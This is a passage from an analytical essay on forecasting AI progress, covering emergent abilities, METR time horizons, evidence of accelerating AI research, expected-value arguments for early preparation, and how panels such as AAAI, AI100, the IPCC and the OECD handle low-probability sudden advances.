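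Methods that most of a field has dismissed can also begin to work. When Hanson presented a paper on probability at a leading AI conference in 1991, an audience member asked how it could be AI, "since it uses math". By 2012 probability was so well established in AI that he could use progress in that area to judge the field's pace. Another neglected method succeeded that same year, when a deep neural network won the image-recognition contest. Specialists in today's methods can say how fast those methods are improving, but they are badly placed to predict when another method will overtake them.

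### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei of Google and his colleagues gathered cases in which language models seemed to acquire abilities suddenly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. On tasks such as adding three-digit numbers, models scored close to zero, or no better than chance, over a wide range of sizes and then improved steeply. Wei and his colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models.

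Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. They found that over 92% of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for nearly right answers. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many characters would have to change to correct an answer, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing harsh scoring rules.

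This explained many graphs well, but it did not make the abilities predictable. Someone who wants a sum added up needs every digit right, so the harsh rule may be the one that matters. A forecaster would also have had to choose the smooth measure in advance and work out what level of it would be useful.

Later work supported parts of both views. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even with a smooth scoring rule. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues at Berkeley found that training small models on a task made the improvement appear at a smaller scale. In some cases, they could then predict whether a model with up to four times the computing power would be able to do the task.

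The first *International AI Safety Report* projected a hundredfold increase in training computation between 2023 and 2026, or about 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a factor of four provides some warning, but less than a year.

### How often does technology jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers updated until 2020, looked for sudden advances in the history of technology. It measures a discontinuity by how many years early an advance came:

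jump in years = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose the record for a type of machine was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine now reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the price of books. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 15 contained a jump of at least a century. Many of these jumps depended on poor early data. Only ten events produced a jump of a century or more that clearly departed from a well-established trend. The first atomic bombs, for example, brought about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive.

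Such jumps averaged about one per thousand years for each trend, which suggests a roughly 1.5% chance of a jump in any one measure over fifteen years. The chance is probably lower for an ordinary trend, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. But a field like AI has many measures that matter, and a jump in any of them could catch people unprepared.

Technology can also keep moving faster without a large jump at the start. The table separates the two kinds of change.

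| Measure | Event | Largest jump at that point | Lasting change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature at which a material superconducts | A new ceramic, 1987 | 140 years | From 0.41 to 5.7 kelvins a year |
| Airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, 1956 | 19 years | From 16 to 129 miles per hour a year |
| Land speed record | First jet-propelled car | Under 10 years | From 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year |
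| Image-recognition errors | AlexNet neural network, 2012 | Under 10 years | Not part of the comparison |
| Rating of the best chess program | None between 1984 and 2018 | Under 10 years | Not part of the comparison |

The first jet car would not have alarmed anyone watching only for sudden jumps in the land speed record, but the record then rose about ninety times as fast as before. The importance of AlexNet, the network that began the rise of deep learning, also clearly lay in what followed, although AI Impacts had only a weak baseline for it, two earlier years of the ImageNet contest.

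A jump of ten years' progress is also much larger in a fast field than in a slow one. The length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled about every seven months for several years. At that rate, a ten-year jump would multiply the length by about 145,000, so AI would suddenly go from half-hour tasks to tasks that take a person 36 working years. Even a two-year jump would multiply it by more than ten. The absence of ten-year jumps in the past should therefore give little reassurance to a government that needs three years to pass a law.

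### Time horizons

The measurements of task length come from METR, which asks skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines an AI system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In its simplest form, the method fits a curve like

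*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half.

OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though the researchers thought growth might have sped up in 2024. By August 2025, growth had sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Horizons grow by a factor of about 6.5 a year at the 2025 rate, compared with about 3.3 at the historical rate.

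Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that progress would be even faster in 2025, with horizons reaching eight hours by August, because companies were greatly increasing reinforcement learning. The companies did increase it, but he did not see a very large jump. Extending the recent trend would have given a better forecast.

The next year, progress was faster than the long-run trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made on January 14, when the best horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but she guessed 24 to allow for the recent acceleration. Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model had reached about 12 hours.

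One such result is weak evidence of a break in the trend, because METR's tests had too few long tasks to measure the model well. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean the model had barely improved on its predecessor, and the high end would mean it had already passed Cotra's forecast for the whole year.

The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. A consistent error in those times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected because multiplying every horizon by the same number does not change the doubling time.

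Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may still not take the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that nearly all tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If AI systems had improved steadily, their horizons should have grown quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and more slowly after that. Horizons instead grew faster after 30 minutes, so the real acceleration may have been larger than the doubling times suggest.

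These are all software tasks, and a computer can check most of them. In November 2026 METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Extending the software trend to all intellectual work would repeat Hanson's mistake in the other direction, by assuming that AI improves at the same pace in every area.

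### A trend break in 2024

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested for acceleration more formally by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checking how well they predicted later results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: METR's horizons, an index of mathematics tests and Epoch's own general index. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, which came from unusual machine-learning problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools.

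On the three measures that accelerated, two separate trend lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. On the general index, Epoch AI measured gains of 14 points a year for reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, and 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the results nearly as well as the two-line fit. The data therefore show that progress sped up, but not whether it will keep speeding up. A forecaster who extends the two-line fit expects steady progress at the new rate, while one who prefers a smooth curve expects the rate to keep rising.

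### Is AI now speeding up AI research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* examined that question at one company. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on unreleased models. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

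The current acceleration in AI research is a break from the trend, and its cause matters more than its size. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. If AI is causing the acceleration, better AI should speed research up further, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year.

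The blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's speedup could be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later. If so, progress would continue at the new rate rather than accelerate again.

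The acceleration in METR's results falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when the calculation includes every company's models, as one would expect if Anthropic were partly catching up. METR also thinks that other factors probably mattered more than AI's contribution in late 2025. But its estimate of that contribution draws on internal evidence. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check the acceleration more easily than the explanation for it.

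In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the rate afterward, but the unreleased models rule that out. He also notes that Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Greenblatt's forecasts leaned too fast in 2025 and then too slow in 2026, an easy mistake to make when correcting the last error just as conditions change.

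Even Anthropic may have noticed the change late. In its review of the company's August risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from that July's models were low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### OpenAI's loss record

The sharpest break so far is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training teaches it to reason or hold a conversation. For *N* pieces of text, it is

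*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Nine months of progress at the new rate equals more than five years at the old rate.

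In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) thought this was mostly catching up. gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the kink matches a model that the company's president had described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, both the slow years and the fast months were unusual, and the average over the whole period is a better guide to future pace than either rate. If loss keeps falling at the new rate well into 2027, catching up will no longer be enough to explain it.

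The capability measures do not show the same break. METR's researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use a longer output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This hypothesis could explain why better prediction of text did not produce an equally sudden rise in test scores.

In 2024 the two kinds of measure had disagreed in the opposite direction. Capability indexes began rising faster with the arrival of reasoning models, while OpenAI's loss kept falling slowly. The two can diverge because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief scientist pointed out when he published the company's own loss curve (Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). A forecaster would have needed both measures to catch both breaks, since the 2024 break did not show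 up in loss and the later one did not show up in test scores.

### When following the trend worked

Simple extrapolation has worked fairly well where people could measure progress. Eighteen of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied never jumped ahead by ten years' worth of progress at once, even though the researchers had gone looking for jumps. Chess ratings had no such jump in 34 years, so anyone extending the line each year would never have been badly surprised. METR's seven-month doubling was a good guide for about five years, and simple extrapolation rules did as well as individual forecasters in the persuasion tournament.

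Extrapolation works best over short periods, because small errors in the rate compound. A forecast that task lengths will double every four months and one that they will double every seven differ by a factor of about 1.6 after six months, which hardly affects any decision, but by a factor of 86 after five years. The AI100 panel of 2016 was looking fifteen years ahead and had no measured trend to extend for general-purpose AI.

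## What would allowing for a sudden advance have changed?

Allowing for a sudden advance would have changed what the 2009 and 2016 panels told the public and when they planned to revisit the subject, but not most of their practical advice. A small chance of much faster progress can greatly raise the chance that AGI arrives before anyone is ready, even though it hardly changes the expected date.

### Two cases instead of one

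Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a hypothetical panel in 2009 thought AGI was 100 years off at the current pace and that preparing for it would take 20 years. From those estimates alone, it could tell governments that they had 80 years before they needed to start preparing.

Now the panel adds a second case. It sees a 10% chance that progress becomes ten times faster after year 5 and stays that fast. In that case the field covers five years' worth of the distance at the old speed and the other 95 years' worth at the new speed, so AGI arrives after

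5 + 95/10 = 14.5 years

The mean over both cases is

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 14.5 = 91.45 years

Allowing for a sudden advance raises the chance that AGI arrives within the 20-year lead time from zero to 10%. The median doesn't move, and the expected date moves from 100 years away to about 91. A minister who hears only the change in the expected date has little reason to change plans.

The fast case puts AGI in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. That is a coincidence, and no evidence that the model is right.

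Even if everyone began preparing in 2009, they would finish 5.5 years too late in the fast case. But they would have 14.5 years to prepare, compared with 9.5 if they waited for the speedup and recognized it at once, or 6.5 if they took three years to recognize it.

More generally, if AGI is *D* years away at the current pace and progress becomes *k* times faster after year *s*, it arrives after

*T* = *s* + (*D* − *s*)/*k*

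Only (*D* − *s*)/*k* of those years come after the speedup. Waiting for the speedup is safe if that interval is at least as long as the lead time. With the panel's numbers, this is true only if progress speeds up by a factor of 4.75 or less.

| Speedup after year 5 | AGI arrives after | Preparation starts in 2009 | Preparation starts at the speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 36.7 years | Ready 16.7 years early | Ready 11.7 years early |
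| 5 times | 24 years | Ready 4 years early | 1 year late |
| 10 times | 14.5 years | 5.5 years late | 10.5 years late |
| 20 times | 9.8 years | 10.3 years late | 15.3 years late |

The date of the speedup matters too. If progress became ten times faster only after year 50, AGI would arrive in year 55. People could begin as late as year 35 and still finish in time, but if they waited for the speedup, they would have five years to do 20 years of work.

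The actual AAAI panel hardly needed a second case, because its members' shortest estimates for human-level AI were 20 years, about as soon as a 20-year program could finish.

### When is an early start worth its cost?

A 10% chance of being unprepared doesn't by itself justify spending money. Let *p* be the probability of the fast case, *H* the harm in that case if everyone waits, *a* the share of that harm an early start would prevent, and *C* the extra cost of starting early. Waiting has an expected cost of *pH*. An early start costs *C* for certain and leaves an expected harm of *p*(1 − *a*)*H*. It is the better choice if

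*C* + *p*(1 − *a*)*H* < *pH*

which simplifies to

*p* × *aH* > *C*

So the panel should recommend preparing early if the probability times the avoidable loss exceeds the cost. The avoidable loss, *aH*, is usually much smaller than the whole loss, because early work may fail and people would do some of it later anyway.

Suppose that reaching AGI with no preparation would cost the world $1 trillion, and that each of the 20 years of preparatory work would prevent an equal share of that harm. In the fast case, starting in 2009 gets 72.5% of the work done, while waiting for the speedup gets 47.5% done. The early start therefore prevents an additional quarter of the harm, or $250 billion. If the fast case has a 10% probability, starting early would be worth paying up to $25 billion for.

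A research program costing $10 million a year for 20 years, or $200 million in total, would be worth funding at any probability above 0.08% if it delivered the whole benefit. Halting AI research for several years might cost $100 billion in lost benefits, so even if it prevented just as much harm, it would be worthwhile only at a probability above 40%. The panel would therefore recommend funding the program and letting AI research continue whether the probability was 1%, 10% or 30%, and wouldn't need to agree on a figure first.

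Other inputs matter more. If preparation takes less than 9.5 years, people can wait for the speedup and still finish, provided they recognize it promptly. If half-finished preparation is worthless, as an unsigned treaty might be, an early start achieves nothing in the tenfold case, because even that start is too late, but in the fivefold case the whole benefit depends on it. At a probability of 10%, the research program has to deliver at least 0.8% of the hoped-for benefit to justify its cost, so the strongest reason to refuse the money would be that research done so early is almost entirely useless.

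### Where might the 10% come from?

A panel could get a rough probability from the field's own past with a rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an event has happened in *s* of *n* past periods, the rule gives the chance that it happens in the next period as

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that the event has a fixed but unknown chance *q* per period, and that every value of *q* between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before we look at the record. It then weights each value by *q*^*s*(1 − *q*)^(*n* − *s*), the probability of the record given that value, and gives the weighted average of *q*.

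AI had existed as a field for about five decades by 2009. If none of those decades contained a breakthrough of the relevant kind, the chance of one in the next decade is 1/7, or 14%. If one of them did, the chance is 2/7, or 29%.

The estimated chance of a breakthrough depends heavily on what counts as one. The field as a whole had never had a lasting tenfold speedup. But the adoption of probability theory changed how much of the field worked, and someone might also count the 1980s commercial boom in expert systems, programs built from specialists' rules. Counting both as successes gives a chance of 3/7, or 43%. A looser definition raises the probability but makes the predicted event less dramatic. If we guess that only one in three breakthroughs like the adoption of probability theory would lead to a tenfold speedup, then one past success implies a chance of such a speedup of 2/7 × 1/3,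 or a little under 10%.

The choice of time unit also affects the estimate, especially when the record is short. After 50 years without a success, the chance of one in the next decade is 14% if we count by decades and 16% if we count by years. After only ten years, it is 33% by decades and 48% by years. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* offers a correction for this problem. It also warns that the rule does particularly badly when the record is short but there is reason to expect a long wait.

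Applied directly to AGI instead of to breakthroughs, the rule gives a 27% chance of AGI within the next 20 years after 53 years without it. But the rule gives 1/2 when there is no record, so it would have put the chance of AGI in the first year of AI research at 50%, which is absurd. In a 2021 study for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson replaced the rule with a more general one whose user chooses the chance of success on the first trial, how fast failures should lower it, when to start counting and what counts as a trial. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* notes that the results depend very heavily on the chance chosen for the first trial.

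In the version closest to Laplace's, the chance of success in the next year after *n* years of failure is

1/(1/*f* + *n*)

where *f* is the chance in the first year. For a panel in 2009, setting *f* at one in 100 gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2029, and setting it at one in 1,000 gives 2%. Neither choice is obviously wrong. AI Impacts' count of century-sized jumps in technology suggests about 1.5% over fifteen years for any one measure, though it leaves out lasting speedups that begin without a jump. Everything from that figure up to Laplace's 29% falls in the range where the imaginary panel's advice stays the same.

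### What the panels would have advised instead

The table applies this reasoning to what the AAAI panel and the first AI100 panel actually recommended.

| Panel | Original advice | After allowing for a sudden advance |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI, 2009 | Tell people that radical outcomes are unlikely and that scientists are comfortable | Changes: publish the range of members' dates and probabilities |
| AAAI, 2009 | Refocus attention on shorter-term challenges | Changes: do long-term work as well |
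| AAAI, 2009 | Define "intelligence explosion" and study its forms (some members) | Changes: the whole panel asks for it, with a budget and a deadline |
| AAAI, 2009 | Research on verifying how complex systems behave | Stands, with more money |
| AAAI, 2009 | Security research before attacks appear | Stands |
| AAAI, 2009 | Work on privacy, explanations and legal liability | Stands |
| AI100, 2016 | No cause for concern about an imminent threat | Changes: say what period this covers and how long preparation takes |
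| AI100, 2016 | Hire government experts; study fairness, security and privacy | Stands |
| AI100, 2016 | Begin debating how to share AI's gains | Stands, and extends to loss of control |
| AI100, 2016 | Avoid inappropriate regulation | Stands, but companies report major advances |
| Both | No conditions for an early review | Changes: name events that would reconvene the panel |

Most of the advice that still holds up doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. AAAI's panel, for example, wanted stronger methods for protecting people's privacy, and its reason was equally good whether AGI was ten years off or a thousand. The same is true of the warning in AI100's overview that predictive policing could build human bias into software.

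The public reassurance would have changed most. An honest version in 2009 might have said that most members expected human-level AI to take many decades, that they saw perhaps a one-in-ten chance it would arrive within 20 years, and that learning to control it could take just as long. That would have been hardly more alarming than what the panel published, and it would have given officials something to act on.

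Whatever the pace of progress, AI100 should also have cut its unsupported claim that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. The panel accepted that change could be sudden in transportation, writing in its overview that a few key technologies had spread AI through the field "with astonishing speed". It could have asked what a few key technologies might do for general-purpose AI.

The panel's forecast for self-driving cars was already overconfident, and considering only a sudden advance would have made it worse. If the panel had also considered a ten-year stall in progress, it would have softened its prediction that cities would soon reorganize around such cars.

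Triggers for review are easy to set but hard to choose well. David McAllester in effect named one in 2009, when he expected people to converse easily with computers before any chain reaction of self-improvement. ChatGPT arguably reached that milestone in 2022. Four years later, METR estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one leading company. By then, a 20-year program started at that milestone would have been only a fifth complete.

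An earlier trigger could have used image recognition, which had a yearly contest from 2010. The panel might have agreed to reconvene if errors fell several times as fast as usual in a single year. That happened in 2012, when the winning error rate dropped from about 26% to 16% after falling only two or three points the year before. Advances that led to little would also have set off similar triggers, but a false alarm would have meant, at most, another weekend meeting at Asilomar.

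AI100's fixed timetable was too rigid to allow for a sudden advance. Its second report came out fourteen months before ChatGPT, and its third came out four years after. With a rule for early review, the program could have published an assessment in 2023, when governments held their first summit on AI safety.

The NSTC would have had the least to change in 2016, because it had already recommended doing long-term research and tracking milestones. It had not estimated how much time would remain once a milestone was reached, or planned how to use that time.

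### Rutherford's moonshine

People who want to prepare early often tell the story of Rutherford's "moonshine" remark and Szilard's idea of the chain reaction a day later. Stuart Russell named his essay *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) after it, and two years later he and Allan Dafoe used the story to argue against Oren Etzioni. A New Zealand newspaper, the Ashburton Guardian, reported Rutherford's speech in *Splitting the Atom* (1933) and told readers that experiments had disproved the hopes of releasing atomic energy.

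Rutherford's claim was narrower than the headlines suggested. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, quotes him in *The Times* calling the process "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". He was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons from a new accelerator, and he was right that they would never yield useful power. Szilard was thinking about neutrons, which have no electric charge and so can enter a nucleus without being repelled. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford knew neutrons might work and deliberately played down the prospect because he feared a terrible new weapon. One of the blog's readers found this implausible, arguing that most scientists are too ambitious to bury a great discovery.

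If Rutherford was hiding what he knew, the story isn't evidence of how well experts forecast. If he wasn't, he was still right about the method he was considering, and readers wrongly extended his conclusion to every other method. The NSTC invited the same mistake when it treated failed attempts to expand narrow systems as a sign that general AI was distant.

The best objection to the Szilard example is that advocates chose it because of how it ended. Physicists who dismissed cold fusion in 1989 were right, but hardly anyone cites them. So the story can't help a panel choose between a probability of 1% and 10%. Also, although Szilard's idea came suddenly, the first working reactor took another nine years, so people who knew about the idea had some time to prepare.

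### Thirty years' notice

Russell has another argument, which doesn't depend on surprise. If astronomers detected an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start planning at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, retold this argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. In his version, anyone who proposed to do nothing yet should at least have a schedule of what to do later and when. He suspected that most people who said it was too early had no such schedule.

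This comparison is a good reply to anyone who treats a distant date as a reason to do nothing. But it assumes that the aliens exist and that we know when they will land. Early AI researchers didn't know when the system they were supposed to prepare for would arrive or how it would be designed, and research aimed at the wrong design may be wasted.

Some of the strongest advocates of early work accepted part of this objection. In 2010, a year after the AAAI panel met, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues conceded in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the risks would become easier to reduce as advanced AI came closer. They therefore recommended work "whose benefits will compound over time".

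Some proposals on their list are still more relevant than others. Theoretical programs that rewrite themselves while provably keeping their goals, and simulations of individual human brains, play little part in how companies now try to control neural networks. Better forecasting, international cooperation, and ways to avoid a race won by whoever gives up the most safety still matter because they don't assume any particular design. It was therefore safer to spend early money on training people, measurement and institutions than on a detailed plan for controlling a machine that nobody could yet describe.

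### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky argues in his essay that waiting for a clear signal is a mistake because no such signal will come. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the essay with his warning that people who wait may not act "until it's too late to help much".

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody did. If the students in a group had acted independently, at least one would have reported it about 98% of the time. Instead, they saw each other sitting calmly and stayed calm too. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody fears looking foolish by leaving.

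He expected every sign of approaching AGI to be open to dispute, like the smoke. Skeptical researchers said they would worry when they could see how to build AGI, when their work stopped feeling difficult, or when AI impressed them in conversation. He argued that it would be too late by then. He also recalled asking a panel of famous researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered, much more tentatively than when they had said AGI was decades away. One predicted that no program would score 80 or 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. A program reached about 70% within months. Models did not pass the predicted range until 2019, so the prediction seems to have held, though narrowly.

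The essay's historical examples are weaker evidence than they look. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he built a reactor that sustained one. But a forecaster who is 90% confident should be wrong one time in ten. Leo Szilard later recalled that Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and that the physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if it means we may die of it. Fermi's estimate may have been reasonable, and Rabi was objecting to his treating a 10% chance as remote.

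One of the essay's readers made a related point with a 20-sided die. Someone who rolls until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that produces it. If the chance of achieving flight had been 2% a year, "fifty years" would have been the right expectation every year until the Wrights flew.

The same arithmetic supports Yudkowsky's practical advice. If the chance of arrival is 2% each year, the expected wait is fifty years, but the chance of arrival within 20 years is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. If the expected wait is a hundred years, that chance is 18%. So forecasters can be right to say "a century" every year even though there is a large chance of arrival within the lead time, without warning.

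He has been proved partly right. After ChatGPT, AI impressed people in conversation, and it became respectable to talk about extinction, as hundreds of researchers did in 2023. That was closer to a fire alarm than he had expected. But experts still disagreed about how near AGI was, and any warning from ChatGPT came late for work that takes 20 years.

### False alarms and tiny probabilities

A panel that raises the alarm whenever it sees a 10% chance of disaster will be wrong nine times out of ten, and after a few false alarms people will stop listening. This is a serious objection to alarming language, but a much weaker one to funding research or publishing a probability, since a weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain doesn't lose credibility when it stays dry.

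Etzioni preferred to wait for warning signs, which he called "canaries" after the birds miners once took underground to detect gas. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum discussion of his proposal, also covers his fears that attention to superintelligence would distract from present harms and that the case for such attention resembled Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. One reply was that canaries help only if they collapse well before AGI arrives. In the two-case model, a tenfold speedup leaves 9.5 years to do 20 years of work.

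The comparison with Pascal shows a real defect in the rule for acting early. Under the rule, a story about a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $100 trillion justifies spending up to $100,000. Anyone can invent thousands of such stories, and nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance. A panel should therefore apply the rule only where some evidence supports the probability, such as a past record, a known mechanism or the informed judgment of several members. The 10% in the model and the 2% and 12% from the more general version of Laplace's rule aren't tiny, since people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely.

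### How climate scientists report what they can't rule out

The IPCC now tells governments about unlikely climate disasters without predicting them. Its 2007 report left faster ice flow to a caveat, but its 2021 report handled the same problem differently. *Summary for Policymakers*, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 meters by 2100 under very high emissions. It added that a rise approaching 2 meters "cannot be ruled out", and showed this as a dashed line on the main graph, outside the likely range. It included low-likelihood outcomes because they "are part of risk assessment".

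The dashed line rests on a storyline, a consistent account of how something could happen, with no probability attached. Here, the floating ice shelves around Antarctica break up earlier than expected, the ice behind them becomes unstable, and Greenland melts faster than projected. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) explains that the writers agreed too little about these processes to estimate how likely they were, but planners could still test a sea wall against them. The IPCC also showed the range of years in which the sea might reach a given height. A panel on AI could likewise give the range of years in which a capability might appear, since a range is easier to compare with a lead time than a single date is.

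The 2024 paper describes how planners use such information. They take cheap steps that make sense in any case, work out how much sea-level rise would make a plan fail, such as 30 centimeters, and watch for signs that it is approaching. Flood managers in New Zealand and the Netherlands already work this way. The paper also shows why a phrase like "low likelihood" isn't enough. In the IPCC's vocabulary, "extremely unlikely" covers anything from 0 to 5%, and a flood manager might respond very differently to 1% and 5%. Most of the paper's writers had worked on IPCC reports, so they are not neutral judges of the method. They acknowledge that scientists who claim to know more than they do can lose the public's trust.

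The practice is still contentious. Third World Network reports that governments planning the IPCC's next report argued about how to treat tipping points and whether to use the word "storyline". The agreed plan, in the IPCC's *AR7 WGI Chapter outlines* (2026), gives abrupt changes and low-likelihood, high-impact events a chapter of their own.

A rough account of how AI might suddenly advance was within reach around 2009, even if it could not match the known physics behind ice sheets. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues listed "enormous datasets" and better hardware, which would make computation-hungry methods feasible, among the advantages that earlier researchers had lacked. Those turned out to be the main ingredients of deep learning's success. Yudkowsky and colleagues also suspected that powerful AI was mainly a software problem that better hardware would not solve, so they did not see how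 much these ingredients would matter. That doubt need not have ruled out a storyline about a sudden advance, since a storyline can be useful even if its writers think it will probably not happen.

### Four futures for 2030

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has since done something similar for AI. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) described four possible futures in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, after reviewing evidence up to October 2025 and interviewing nine experts, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio.

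| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Many tasks that take a person hours, but unreliably and with much help |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take a person a month |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at most or all mental work |

The experts mostly expected progress to slow or continue, but all of them considered a wide range of scenarios plausible. Hobbs and colleagues told governments to plan for the full range. The International AI Safety Report drew on the scenarios for its own range of outcomes. The British government has also published a set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in which progress slows, continues or takes off.

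The OECD paper, a working paper that doesn't represent the organization's official view, assigns no probabilities. Omitting them is defensible when experts have so little confidence in their forecasts, but a finance ministry can't apply the decision rule without at least a rough range for *p*. The paper also doesn't name events that should make governments give one scenario more weight. By December 2026, agents often managed day-long software tasks, roughly what the slow scenario describes for 2030, so governments could already give less weight to a stall, at least for software.

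Each scenario also has variations in which progress is uneven, and these may be the most useful part. In one variation of the continued-progress scenario, AI is "digital only". In 2016 the AI100 panel expected self-driving cars soon and general-purpose software much later, if at all. A scenario in which AI mastered office work before it could drive would have helped the panel question both expectations.
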